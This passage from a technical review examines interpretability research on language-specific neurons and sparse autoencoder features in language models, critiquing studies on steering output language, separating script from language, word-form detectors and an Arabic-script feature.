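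Tang and colleagues raised language neurons to their average activation for the language of the question. The share of answers in that language rose from 70 to 96 per cent on average over six languages, but the quality of the answers, as scored by GPT-4, rose only from 3.79 to 3.95. Gurgurov and colleagues add the average to the existing activation instead of replacing it. If a neuron's activations on two tokens are 0.1 and 0.9 and its average is 0.5, replacement gives 0.5 for both, while addition gives 0.6 and 1.4. Gurgurov's team considers addition less destructive because it preserves the difference between the tokens, but it can push a neuron well above its usual range.

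People mostly use models trained to follow instructions, and they often say which language they want. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested the method of Kojima and colleagues under these conditions, with four models, six languages and two tasks. They report that answers in the wrong language became only 0.83 per cent less common on average. The 48 results in their main table show a larger average reduction of about 2.5 percentage points, but 70 per cent of that comes from one model, BLOOMZ, on Japanese. The intervention sometimes made the problem worse. The larger of the two LLaMA-2 models wrote 18 per cent of its Chinese news summaries in the wrong language before the intervention and 31 per cent after it.

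The intervention usually made words in the target language more likely, but not likely enough to be chosen. For example, if boosting lowers the probability of an English word from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises that of its Japanese equivalent from 0.2 to 0.4, a model that always picks the most likely word will still write in English. Xie and colleagues also found that the content of many answers changed, even when the language did not.

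### Selecting neurons by their contribution to the output

LAPE selects neurons by when they fire, which need not reflect how much they contribute. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, start from the output instead. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the model's prediction and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. This gives each neuron a relevance for each text. They then select neurons whose relevance has a high kurtosis in one language and a low one in the others:

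kurtosis = average of (*R* − *μ*)⁴ / *σ*⁴,

where *R* is the relevance, *μ* its mean and *σ* its standard deviation. Only afterwards do they set the selected neurons to zero to test them.

Kurtosis is an odd choice for finding the neurons a model needs to process a language, because it favours neurons that matter greatly on only a few texts. If a neuron's relevance is 10 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 98. If its relevance is 10 on half of the texts and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. LAPE, by contrast, favours neurons that fire on most tokens. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct estimate. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the prediction's log probability, which approximates the effect of setting the neuron to zero.

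Le and Li compared the effects of selected sets of neurons with those of random sets of the same size on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They used multiple-choice tests in three languages, on which guessing gives 25 per cent. They did not compare how many neurons the sets share.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| LAPE, English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
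| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, for English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Removing the neurons LAPE identified made almost no difference, and did less damage than removing random neurons in every comparison. Removing CRANE's English and Vietnamese sets did far more damage. CRANE's Chinese set failed the basic control, because removing a random set lowered the Chinese score more.

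Le and Li say that CRANE isolates language-specific components more precisely than activation-based methods, but the table supports a weaker claim. Masking the Vietnamese set removed all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, but also about half of it in English and two thirds in Chinese. Masking the English set removed 53 per cent of the advantage in English and 75 per cent in Vietnamese. These neurons clearly matter, but many of them seem to be needed for all three languages.

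### Writing in a language and understanding it

Tang and colleagues attribute a model's proficiency in a language mainly to its language-specific neurons. This combines two claims, that the neurons influence which language the model writes in and that they hold its ability to understand that language. The boosting experiments are strong evidence for the first claim, at least when the prompt doesn't make clear which language to use.

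Higher perplexity can't show that a model understands a text less well. Suppose a model gives the correct next Chinese word a probability of 0.4. If switching off neurons shifts half of that probability to the English equivalent, the perplexity on that word doubles, even though the model understands the text just as well. The scores GPT-4 gives have a similar problem, because an answer may lose points for being in the wrong language. Tang and colleagues switched off a model's neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked it in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest. It replied in a jumble of Traditional Chinese and English, but the reply was on topic, so the model had evidently understood the question.

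Multiple-choice tests separate the two claims better, since the model doesn't have to write in the language. On these tests, removing LAPE's neurons had almost no effect. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal and colleagues conclude that adjusting these neurons does not help a model apply in one language what it has learned in another. That would be surprising if the neurons held most of the model's understanding.

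The neurons that support understanding may not look language-specific. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports neurons that move a text's internal representation between a space specific to its language and a space shared across languages. It describes these neurons as essential for reasoning. Many of them respond to several languages, so a method that looks for neurons exclusive to one language would tend to miss them.

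## Script or language: tests that change the text

A neuron that fires on Hindi text but not on English text may be responding to the language or only to its script, Devanagari. Running the model on more Hindi text won't show which if all of it is in Devanagari.

*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE, the entropy score that is low when a neuron fires mostly for one language, to ParsBERT, a language model trained only on Persian. Japanese had the most neurons and Hindi and Russian had a moderate number, while English, French, German and Turkish had few or none. A model trained only on Persian is unlikely to have many neurons for the Japanese language, and the paper suggests that the difference in script explains the high count. Script would also explain the low counts, because English, French, German and Turkish all use Latin letters. A neuron that responds to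 those letters fires for all four languages, so its entropy is too high for LAPE to select it.

### Romanising the same sentences

One way to separate script from language is to write the same sentences in different scripts. Verma and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. They used FLORES+, a collection in which every sentence has a translation in every language, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. They used a program to romanise the text in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Urdu, once with diacritics, such as the bar in "ā", and once without. English and Spanish were already in Latin letters.

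The team used LAPE to select a set of neurons for each of the three versions of the text, and compared the sets using Jaccard similarity. They also applied a version of LAPE to the features of sparse autoencoders. For both neurons and features, the similarity between a language's native and romanised sets was typically below 0.3. The similarity between romanised sets and the English set was near zero.

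Verma and colleagues call the native and romanised sets "near-disjoint", but Jaccard similarity makes overlaps look small. Two sets of 100 units with a similarity of *J* share 200*J*/(1 + *J*) units.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Shared units, out of 100 in each set |
|---|---|---|
| Native and romanised, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.11 | 20 |
| Native and romanised, Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 40 |
| Top of the typical range | 0.30 | 46 |
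| Original and shuffled word order | 0.60 | 75 |

In the larger Llama model, about two fifths of the units stay the same when the script changes, so "near-disjoint" is an exaggeration. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with a similarity of 0.25 share 400, whereas two random sets of that size from this model would share about two. Still, most of the units change, which they shouldn't if they respond to Hindi regardless of how it is written.

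The overlap also varies with depth. For neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, it peaks at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16. For sparse autoencoder features, it is low in every layer. Some separation in the first layers is unavoidable because the two versions of a sentence enter the model as different tokens, but Verma and colleagues argue that tokenisation alone can't explain why the separation persists so far into the model.

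### What the selection leaves out

Because the three runs were separate, a neuron that responds to Hindi in any script, and to nothing else, should score well in each one. If a single entropy score had included native and romanised Hindi as separate categories, LAPE would have penalised any neuron that fired for both, and the method itself would have guaranteed the low overlap.

But each run compares Hindi with the other ten languages, and their text changes too. Suppose a neuron fires on 60 per cent of Hindi tokens in either script. In the other languages, it fires on 10 per cent of tokens in Latin letters and 2 per cent in any other script. In the native run, only English and Spanish are in Latin letters, and the neuron's entropy is 1.41. In the romanised run, all ten are, and its entropy rises to 2.10, close to the maximum of 2.40. LAPE might select the neuron in the native run and reject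 it in the romanised one, although its response to Hindi hasn't changed. Some of the turnover could therefore come from changes to the other languages' text.

Verma and colleagues conclude from the low overlap with English that romanised text occupies its own region, separate from native text and English. The overlap is much weaker evidence for this than it seems. A neuron that responds to Latin letters fires for all 11 languages in the romanised run, so its entropy is near the maximum and LAPE excludes it. Romanised Hindi could therefore activate every Latin-letter neuron in the model without any of them appearing in its set.

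Differences in the number of neurons per language also limit the Jaccard similarity. Gurgurov and colleagues counted 61 neurons for English and 781 for Hindi in Llama-3.1-8B. Even if all 61 were among the 781, the similarity would be only 0.08.

The romanised sets are also evidence against the idea that these units follow script. Even when every language is written in Latin letters, LAPE finds units that fire mostly for Hindi, and these units can't be responding to the alphabet. The sets for the two romanised versions of a language overlap only slightly more than the native and romanised sets do, although both romanised versions use Latin script. This suggests that many of the units follow particular spellings or common tokens. Dropping a diacritic can change how the model splits a word into tokens, so it could affect such a unit in much the same way as a new alphabet does.

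A more direct test would take the neurons identified for native-script Hindi and measure how often each one fires on romanised Hindi. That would distinguish neurons that stop firing from those that still fire but miss the cut-off. The cut-off is especially strict for sparse autoencoder features, which must fire in at least 98 per cent of a language's sentences. A feature that fires in 99 per cent of the native sentences but 97 per cent of the romanised ones is excluded from the romanised set.

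### Whether the models can read the romanised text

A model might also fail to activate its Hindi neurons because it doesn't recognise romanised text as Hindi. To check this, Verma and colleagues showed the models eight examples, then had them translate both the native and romanised text into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a human translation and is 1 for a perfect match. In each pair below, the first score is for native text and the second for romanised text.

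| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68, 0.42 | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66, 0.36 | 0.77, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58, 0.14 | 0.72, 0.42 | 0.76, 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.29 | 0.72, 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47, 0.07 | 0.68, 0.19 | 0.73, 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.54, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.14 | 0.71, 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the larger models understand romanised text and still process it separately. The scores support this for Russian and Bulgarian, but not for Japanese or Urdu. In Llama-3.2-1B, which most of the experiments use, comprehension of romanised Hindi was very poor. The average overlap also rises from 0.11 in the smaller Llama model to 0.25 in the larger one, as comprehension improves. Poor comprehension may therefore explain part of the separation in the smaller model. The strongest case is Russian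 in the larger models, where Verma and colleagues say the separation persists even though translation from romanised text is nearly as good as from Cyrillic.

Automatic romanisation also produces text that few people would write. Devanagari consonants carry an unwritten "a", so a letter-by-letter conversion of the Hindi word for "time" gives "samaya", while people usually type "samay". A model could handle everyday romanised Hindi well and still handle the converted version poorly.

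### Shuffling the words

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence without changing the words themselves or their letters. When they selected the units again, the new sets overlapped much more with the original ones this time. The overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Korean. Neurons for languages in Latin script were also fairly stable, but the sparse autoencoder features for those languages changed somewhat more.

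The shuffling result is good evidence that the selected units don't depend much on word order. It is weaker evidence that they respond to script, because shuffled Hindi is still recognisably Hindi, and a neuron that represented the language itself should also be selected after shuffling. LAPE also favours neurons that fire on most tokens of a language, and these are unlikely to depend on word order. The result is more useful as a baseline for romanisation. About a quarter of the units change when the same words are shuffled, so we shouldn't attribute all the turnover under romanisation to the new letters.

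### Replacing Hindi activations with English ones

To test what the neurons do, the team divided the native Hindi set into overlap neurons, which LAPE also selected for romanised Hindi, and native-only neurons, which it didn't. While the model processed Hindi, they replaced the activation of each neuron in one group with its average on English text. While the model processed English, they used the averages on Hindi text instead. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the intact model's, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

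| Text and neurons replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native-only | 0.31 (0.97) | 7.74 (0.95) |
| Hindi, overlap | 1.05 (0.98) | 1.06 (0.99) |
| English, native-only | 1.50 (0.96) | 0.82 (1.00) |
| English, overlap | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) |

Replacing the native-only Hindi neurons cut the small model's perplexity to less than a third. A drop like this normally means better prediction, but the model hadn't learned anything about Hindi. Verma and colleagues looked at its output and found that it had often switched from Hindi to fluent English, where it assigns higher probabilities to its tokens. For example, if the model typically gives each token a probability of 0.05 in its Hindi and 0.16 in its English, switching to English lowers the perplexity from 1/0.05 = 20 to about 6, a ratio of 0.31.

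This explanation works only if the score covers text the model wrote itself. On a fixed Hindi text, a model inclined to switch to English would give the correct Hindi tokens less probability, so its perplexity would rise. Perplexity did rise almost eightfold in Llama-3-8B, which Verma and colleagues attribute to switches into other languages, such as Bengali. Perplexity is a poor measure of what the neurons do when language switching can explain both a large fall and a large rise. Counting the outputs in each language would be clearer.

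The reported changes also imply that the intact Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of roughly 2,400 on English, which is implausibly high for a model that writes fluent English.

The random neurons are also a weak baseline. Most neurons have similar averages in both languages, so swapping the averages changes little, while a neuron that LAPE chose for Hindi has a very different average in English. The ablation shows that the native-only neurons help keep the Llama models writing in Hindi, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

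It is less clear whether the overlap neurons matter. The paper's main text presents neurons that are stable under changes of script or word order as necessary for generation, but its appendix suggests that script-independent representations aren't causally important. The Llama results fit the appendix, since replacing the overlap neurons changed perplexity by only about 5 per cent. But in Gemma-2-2B, replacing the Hindi overlap neurons more than doubled perplexity, and replacing the native-only ones lowered it by 32 per cent.

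Setting neurons to zero caused more informative failures. Doing this to the Hindi neurons that had survived shuffling multiplied perplexity by 2.8 in Llama-3.2-1B and by 4.3 in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.2-1B also began to mix scripts within a word, for example writing the name "Lockwood" with a Devanagari first letter and Latin letters for the rest. Removing random neurons didn't cause this. A model that was merely failing to stay in Hindi should switch scripts at the end of a word, so these neurons probably help it keep to one script. The perplexity results for Gemma-2-2B are too erratic to add much, because removing random neurons multiplied its perplexity on Chinese by 0.15 in one test and by 3.15 in another.

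### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian makes it easier to separate the effect of script from that of language, because people commonly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and text can be converted from one to the other without changing the words. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used 30 sets of sentences to compare sparse autoencoder features in five Gemma 3 models. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence, then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the active features of different sentences.

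| Sentences compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and a paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian sentence and a paraphrase in the other script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

The similarity between versions of the same sentence in both scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, to 0.65 in the largest, with 27 billion. The similarity between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. Changing the script altered the features more than paraphrasing did in the smallest model, but less in models with 4 billion or more parameters.

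This result and that of Verma and colleagues could both be true of the same model, though they seem to conflict, because Karne counted every active feature, whereas LAPE keeps only those that fire mostly for one language. Suppose a sentence activates 100 features in each script, of which 70 concern its meaning and grammar and are the same in both, while the other 30 follow the spelling and are entirely different. The two sets share 70 of 130 distinct features, a similarity of 0.54. If the 70 also fire for the same content in other languages, LAPE discards them and compares only the 30 in each script, which have a similarity of zero.

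The difference may have other causes. Gemma 3 was probably trained on a great deal of Serbian in both alphabets, while automatically romanised Bengali is rare. Karne's sample is also small. The last token of a sentence may be the same full stop in both scripts, but the comparison with unrelated sentences largely controls for this, because they would share the full stop too. Karne didn't alter any features, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses the shared ones.

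### Attention heads that choose the script

Verma and colleagues studied only feed-forward blocks. *The Latin Substrate* looks for the choice of script in attention heads. Its main method is patching, which copies part of the model's activity on one input into a run on another.

The researchers took 50 pairs of sentences, each in native script and in romanised form. They recorded the output of every head at the last token of the native version, then copied one head's output at a time into the run on the romanised version. For each head they measured the change in

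*m* = ln(*P*ₙ / *P*ₗ),

where *P*ₙ is the total probability of next tokens that begin with a native letter and *P*ₗ is the total for those that begin with a Latin letter. For example, if patching a head raises *P*ₙ from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers *P*ₗ from 0.9 to 0.5, *m* rises from −2.2 to 0.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads in the later layers had large effects on *m* and most had almost none. The team tested the heads on 70 new prompts in romanised Hindi, to which the model normally replies in Latin letters. When they patched the five strongest heads throughout the reply, the model wrote in Devanagari every time. Patching them only at the first token changed the script for 36 per cent of the prompts. Patching five random heads never changed it, and patching fewer of the strongest heads mostly failed to.

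Changing replies from Devanagari to Latin script was harder. No single head strongly promoted Latin letters, and patching the same five heads into replies to Devanagari prompts produced Latin script 77 per cent of the time. Setting the ten strongest heads to zero produced it for only 20 per cent of the prompts. The heads are therefore enough to make the model reply in Devanagari, but they usually aren't necessary, so other parts of the model must be able to produce the script without them.

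Heads found using Arabic could also switch Russian between Cyrillic and Latin letters, which suggests that they handle script in general rather than one language. However, the results were weaker in some of the larger models, where the choice may involve more than ten heads. Script and language also don't separate completely in the outputs. In one example, the model was asked in Marathi for a short story. Patching changed its answer from Devanagari to Latin letters, but the patched answer was in Hindi. The test of transfer to new languages checked only the characters, so it would count this as a successful change of script.

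The team found a similar imbalance when they worked with directions instead of heads. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for romanised Hindi and Arabic from those for the native scripts. Subtracting this direction from the model's activations during generation turned Greek, Thai and Cyrillic output into Latin letters. Adding it for languages in Latin script had inconsistent effects, sometimes pushing Polish towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic letters. The direction seems to represent "not Latin" rather than any particular script.

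Feed-forward neurons may still play an important role. The researchers say that these neurons, including the language-specific ones, may compute signals that the heads then use. One could test this by replacing the activations of the native-only Hindi neurons and checking whether the output of the five heads changes. If it did, the neurons and heads would be parts of one circuit; otherwise, the neurons would have to influence the script by another route.

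### Neurons that follow the form of a word

A single language can also use one spelling for different meanings. The English word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, so a neuron that responds to both may be detecting the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that researchers could mistake such a neuron for an example of superposition.

One study took 407 English nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings and compared feed-forward activations for four kinds of sentence pair. The similarities in this table are invented.

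| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Different word | 0.2 | 0.1 |

They summarise the effect of form with the ratio

*R* = (*S*ᵥ − *S*ₘ) / (*S*₂ − *S*₀),

where *S*ᵥ is the similarity when only the word is the same, *S*ₘ when only the meaning is, *S*₂ when both are and *S*₀ when neither is. Here *R* = (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does.

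The ratio was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It generally fell with depth, for example from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, so meaning has relatively more influence in later layers.

The test is likely to favour form for two reasons. First, synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning, whereas a shared word has exactly the same form. Second, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded activations at the word itself, and GPT-2 processes text from left to right. In "the bank was muddy", it processes "bank" before "muddy" shows which kind of bank is meant. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, and its ratio was lower in most layers, with a minimum of 0.21. The ratio was still positive, so the missing context can't be the whole explanation.

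The evidence about individual neurons is less secure. Ait Hou and Hwa selected the neurons in GPT-2 that responded most consistently and specifically to each word, without using any information about meaning. They classed 67.3 per cent of these "form detectors" as "sense-blind" because the neuron's average activations for the word's two meanings differed by less than half a standard deviation. But they had only about ten sentences per meaning, and with samples that small, random variation would put nearly 30 per cent of neurons above this threshold even if none distinguished the meanings. The result is consistent with form detectors ignoring meaning, but any group of neurons that ignore meaning would give a similar figure, so it needs to be compared with the share among all neurons.

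They also removed neurons in groups of 142 by replacing their activations with their averages. Removing the neurons selective for one meaning, sense B, raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other, sense A. Removing the sense-A neurons raised perplexity by 0.55 on sense-A sentences and lowered it by 0.10 on sense-B sentences. Removing sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by no more than 0.17. However, removing random neurons lowered perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.64, a larger change than the targeted removal produced. The sense-B result is therefore persuasive, but the sense-A result isn't clearly distinguishable from noise.

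Sparse autoencoders didn't remove the effect. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active on these words responded about equally to both meanings. Not all of these features are word detectors, though. One feature in GPT-2 responded this way to 232 different words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and fired on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. It fires too often to identify the form of any particular word, though Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes lexical form.

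If many neurons follow word forms, that would help explain why romanisation changes so many language units. A group of neurons that respond to common Hindi words in Devanagari would look like a representation of Hindi in tests that kept the spelling the same. But a detector for a single word would fire too rarely for LAPE to select it, so the selected neurons would have to respond to many words, or to pieces of words that occur throughout the language.

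### Grammatical features that languages share

The clearest evidence against a purely surface-based view comes from grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent properties such as tense, gender and number in 23 languages. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and another on the middle layer of Aya-23-8B, a model built for those languages.

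For each language and property, the researchers trained a probe to read the property from the model's activations. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the probe and kept the 32 most influential. For some properties, different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it, including French and Hebrew, which use different scripts.

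Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' accuracy in Llama-3-8B to 61 per cent on average, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as far, to 64 per cent. But a probe may use information that the model does not, so they also altered features while the model translated, and report that they could change properties such as tense and number precisely. The training text may have favoured shared features, because the autoencoders learned from mostly English text and had little opportunity to learn a feature that exists only in Hindi grammar.

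These findings are compatible with low overlap between native and romanised sets. A feature that fires equally often on plural nouns in 23 languages has an entropy of ln 23 = 3.14, the highest possible, so LAPE would never select it. Verma and colleagues looked only at units that distinguish languages, while Brinkmann and colleagues selected features by their effect on grammar. Verma and colleagues describe the two lines of work as complementary and accept that language-neutral components exist.

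The stronger claim that models process different scripts through "disjoint subspaces" does conflict with the shared features. LAPE selects only a small minority of units, and selects them because they are not shared, so they can't support a claim about the rest of the model. Karne's comparison of all active features is evidence against the claim, at least for Serbian. Brinkmann and colleagues compared different languages rather than one language in two scripts, so their features haven't been tested on romanised text. If the shared gender feature still fired on romanised Hindi, that would be direct evidence that representations of grammar survive a change of script even when most of the language-specific units do not.

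## Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical features, and Gorton found extra curve detectors, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than single neurons. An SAE learns directions in a layer that suit its training objective, so how far its features can be trusted depends partly on what that objective rewards.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run a finished model on a large amount of data, record the activations of one layer, and train the SAE to reproduce them. For each list of activations *x*, the SAE's encoder calculates the strength of every feature *i*:

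*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is a list of weights, *b* is a baseline that the SAE subtracts from the activations, and *c*ᵢ is the feature's own bias. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the features:

*x*′ = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, with one number per neuron. The directions together form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training minimises

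loss = |*x* − *x*′|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The directions have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening the directions to match.

Here is an invented layer in which two neurons carry three features:

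| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Arabic feature | Hebrew feature | Korean feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hebrew | 0.03 | 1.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean | 1.26 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 1 is above its average of 1 for Arabic and Korean, and neuron 2 is above its average of 1 for Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to these averages, the directions for Arabic, Hebrew and Korean are (0.71, 0.71), (−0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, −0.97), which are 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of superposition. If the encoder uses the same numbers as weights, with no bias, Arabic text gives the Arabic feature 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 1 and the other two about −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

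A single Arabic feature with a strength of 1 reconstructs the Arabic activations perfectly, for a penalty of *λ*. A dictionary with one direction per neuron could also reconstruct them, but it would need two features at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. The penalty therefore favours the direction that represents Arabic. It also pushes feature strengths below their true values. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss (1 − *f*)² + *λf* is smallest when the estimated strength *f* is 1 − *λ*/2. Some newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features for each input.

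The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not measure whether its features are meaningful. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them and relied partly on inspecting the features by hand. SAE features therefore need the same kinds of tests as neurons.

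### Curve features between the neurons

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of the network, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. For mixed3b, the SAE covered only the part of the layer that uses 5 by 5 windows, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

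Gorton then repeated the 2020 drawn-curve test on features instead of neurons. Some features closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded most strongly to curves at orientations between those that activate the neurons most. Because the SAE was trained only on photographs, the drawings were an independent check on its features.

A feature can peak at an angle where no neuron does because it combines several neurons. Suppose that one neuron prefers curves at 0 degrees and another prefers curves at 60 degrees:

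| Angle of curve | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum − 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 60° | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

A feature that adds the two activations, with a bias of −1.2, responds to the curve at 30 degrees and not to the others. In this example, the "missing" detector is a combination of two existing neurons. The real features may also draw on polysemantic neurons that nobody had linked to curves. The drawings can't distinguish these cases. They also can't show whether later layers use the combination, but switching off the new features would test that.

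The SAEs also split neurons other than the double curve detector 3b:359. Researchers who sorted the early neurons by hand could not classify neuron 44 in the network's second layer. Its SAE features respond to brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. Another neuron, 3b:376, responds to boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton checked features on photographs from ten levels of activation, not just the highest, but presents the results as examples rather than a systematic survey.

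Training on only one part of the layer was also a limitation. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely within the 5 by 5 part, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weights there. The curve features were among the most concentrated, so this limitation should affect them less than most others.

### A feature for Arabic script

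Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one with 4,096 features. One of these features, A/1/3450, fires on text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu.

To measure its specificity, they needed a definition of Arabic script that didn't depend on the feature. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps the script's characters in known blocks. The team used these blocks to estimate

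score = ln(*P*(*s* | Arabic script) / *P*(*s*)),

which is positive when a string *s* is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training text as a whole. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of those on which the feature fires, about 620 times its usual share. The proportion rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. As with the curve neuron, the weak activations are the least reliable.

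Sensitivity, the share of Arabic-script tokens that the feature catches, was lower. The feature's activation had a 0.74 correlation with the score over 40 million tokens. If both were on-off signals, that correlation and a specificity of 81 per cent would imply a sensitivity of 0.74²/0.81, or about two thirds. Many of the misses were systematic. The feature did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another feature fired on all five. When the tokeniser splits a character in two, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last piece, and a different feature fires on the first. A/1/3450 is one of several features that together cover Arabic script.

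The feature fires for three languages, so "script" is a better label than "Arabic". Because the score is based only on characters, it can't show whether the feature responds more to one of those languages.

No single neuron comes close to matching the Arabic script feature. Among the top 20 examples for every neuron in the layer, the team found just one in Arabic script. The feature's direction has 27 entries with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activations most closely track the feature's responds to a mixture of languages, and Arabic script is only a small part of that mixture. Languages are well suited to sharing a neuron because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

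The SAE learned only from the layer's activations, so its features could describe the text without affecting the model's output. Bricken and colleagues therefore removed the Arabic-script feature's contribution and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic-script tokens got worse, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and fixed the feature at its highest observed activation. They report that the generated text then matched the feature's label. The feature therefore responds to Arabic script and also makes the model more likely to produce it.

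A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random initialization, has a similar feature, B/1/1334. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the output have a correlation of only 0.23 across the vocabulary. Both features strongly promote Arabic-script tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens look like unrelated noise, which the team attributes to superposition.

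The researchers had chosen this feature because it was easy to test. To see whether typical features were as clear, one researcher rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

### Features for single languages

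In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for language features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They scored each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average over nine others. A feature that averages 8 on Chinese and 0.5 elsewhere scores 7.5, while one that averages 0.6 on Chinese and never fires elsewhere scores 0.6. Unlike LAPE, this score favors features that activate strongly. For most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest.

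One experiment tested whether these features respond to individual words or to the surrounding text, using sentences that ended in a noun from another language. A Spanish feature responded more to a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence than to the same noun alone, while the feature for the noun's own language responded less. The Korean noun had the same letters in both cases, so the change can't be due to script. The Spanish feature still responded most to Spanish nouns, so both the word and its context affect the response.

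Deng and colleagues then removed language features with directional ablation:

*x*′ = *x* − (*d* · *x*) *d*.

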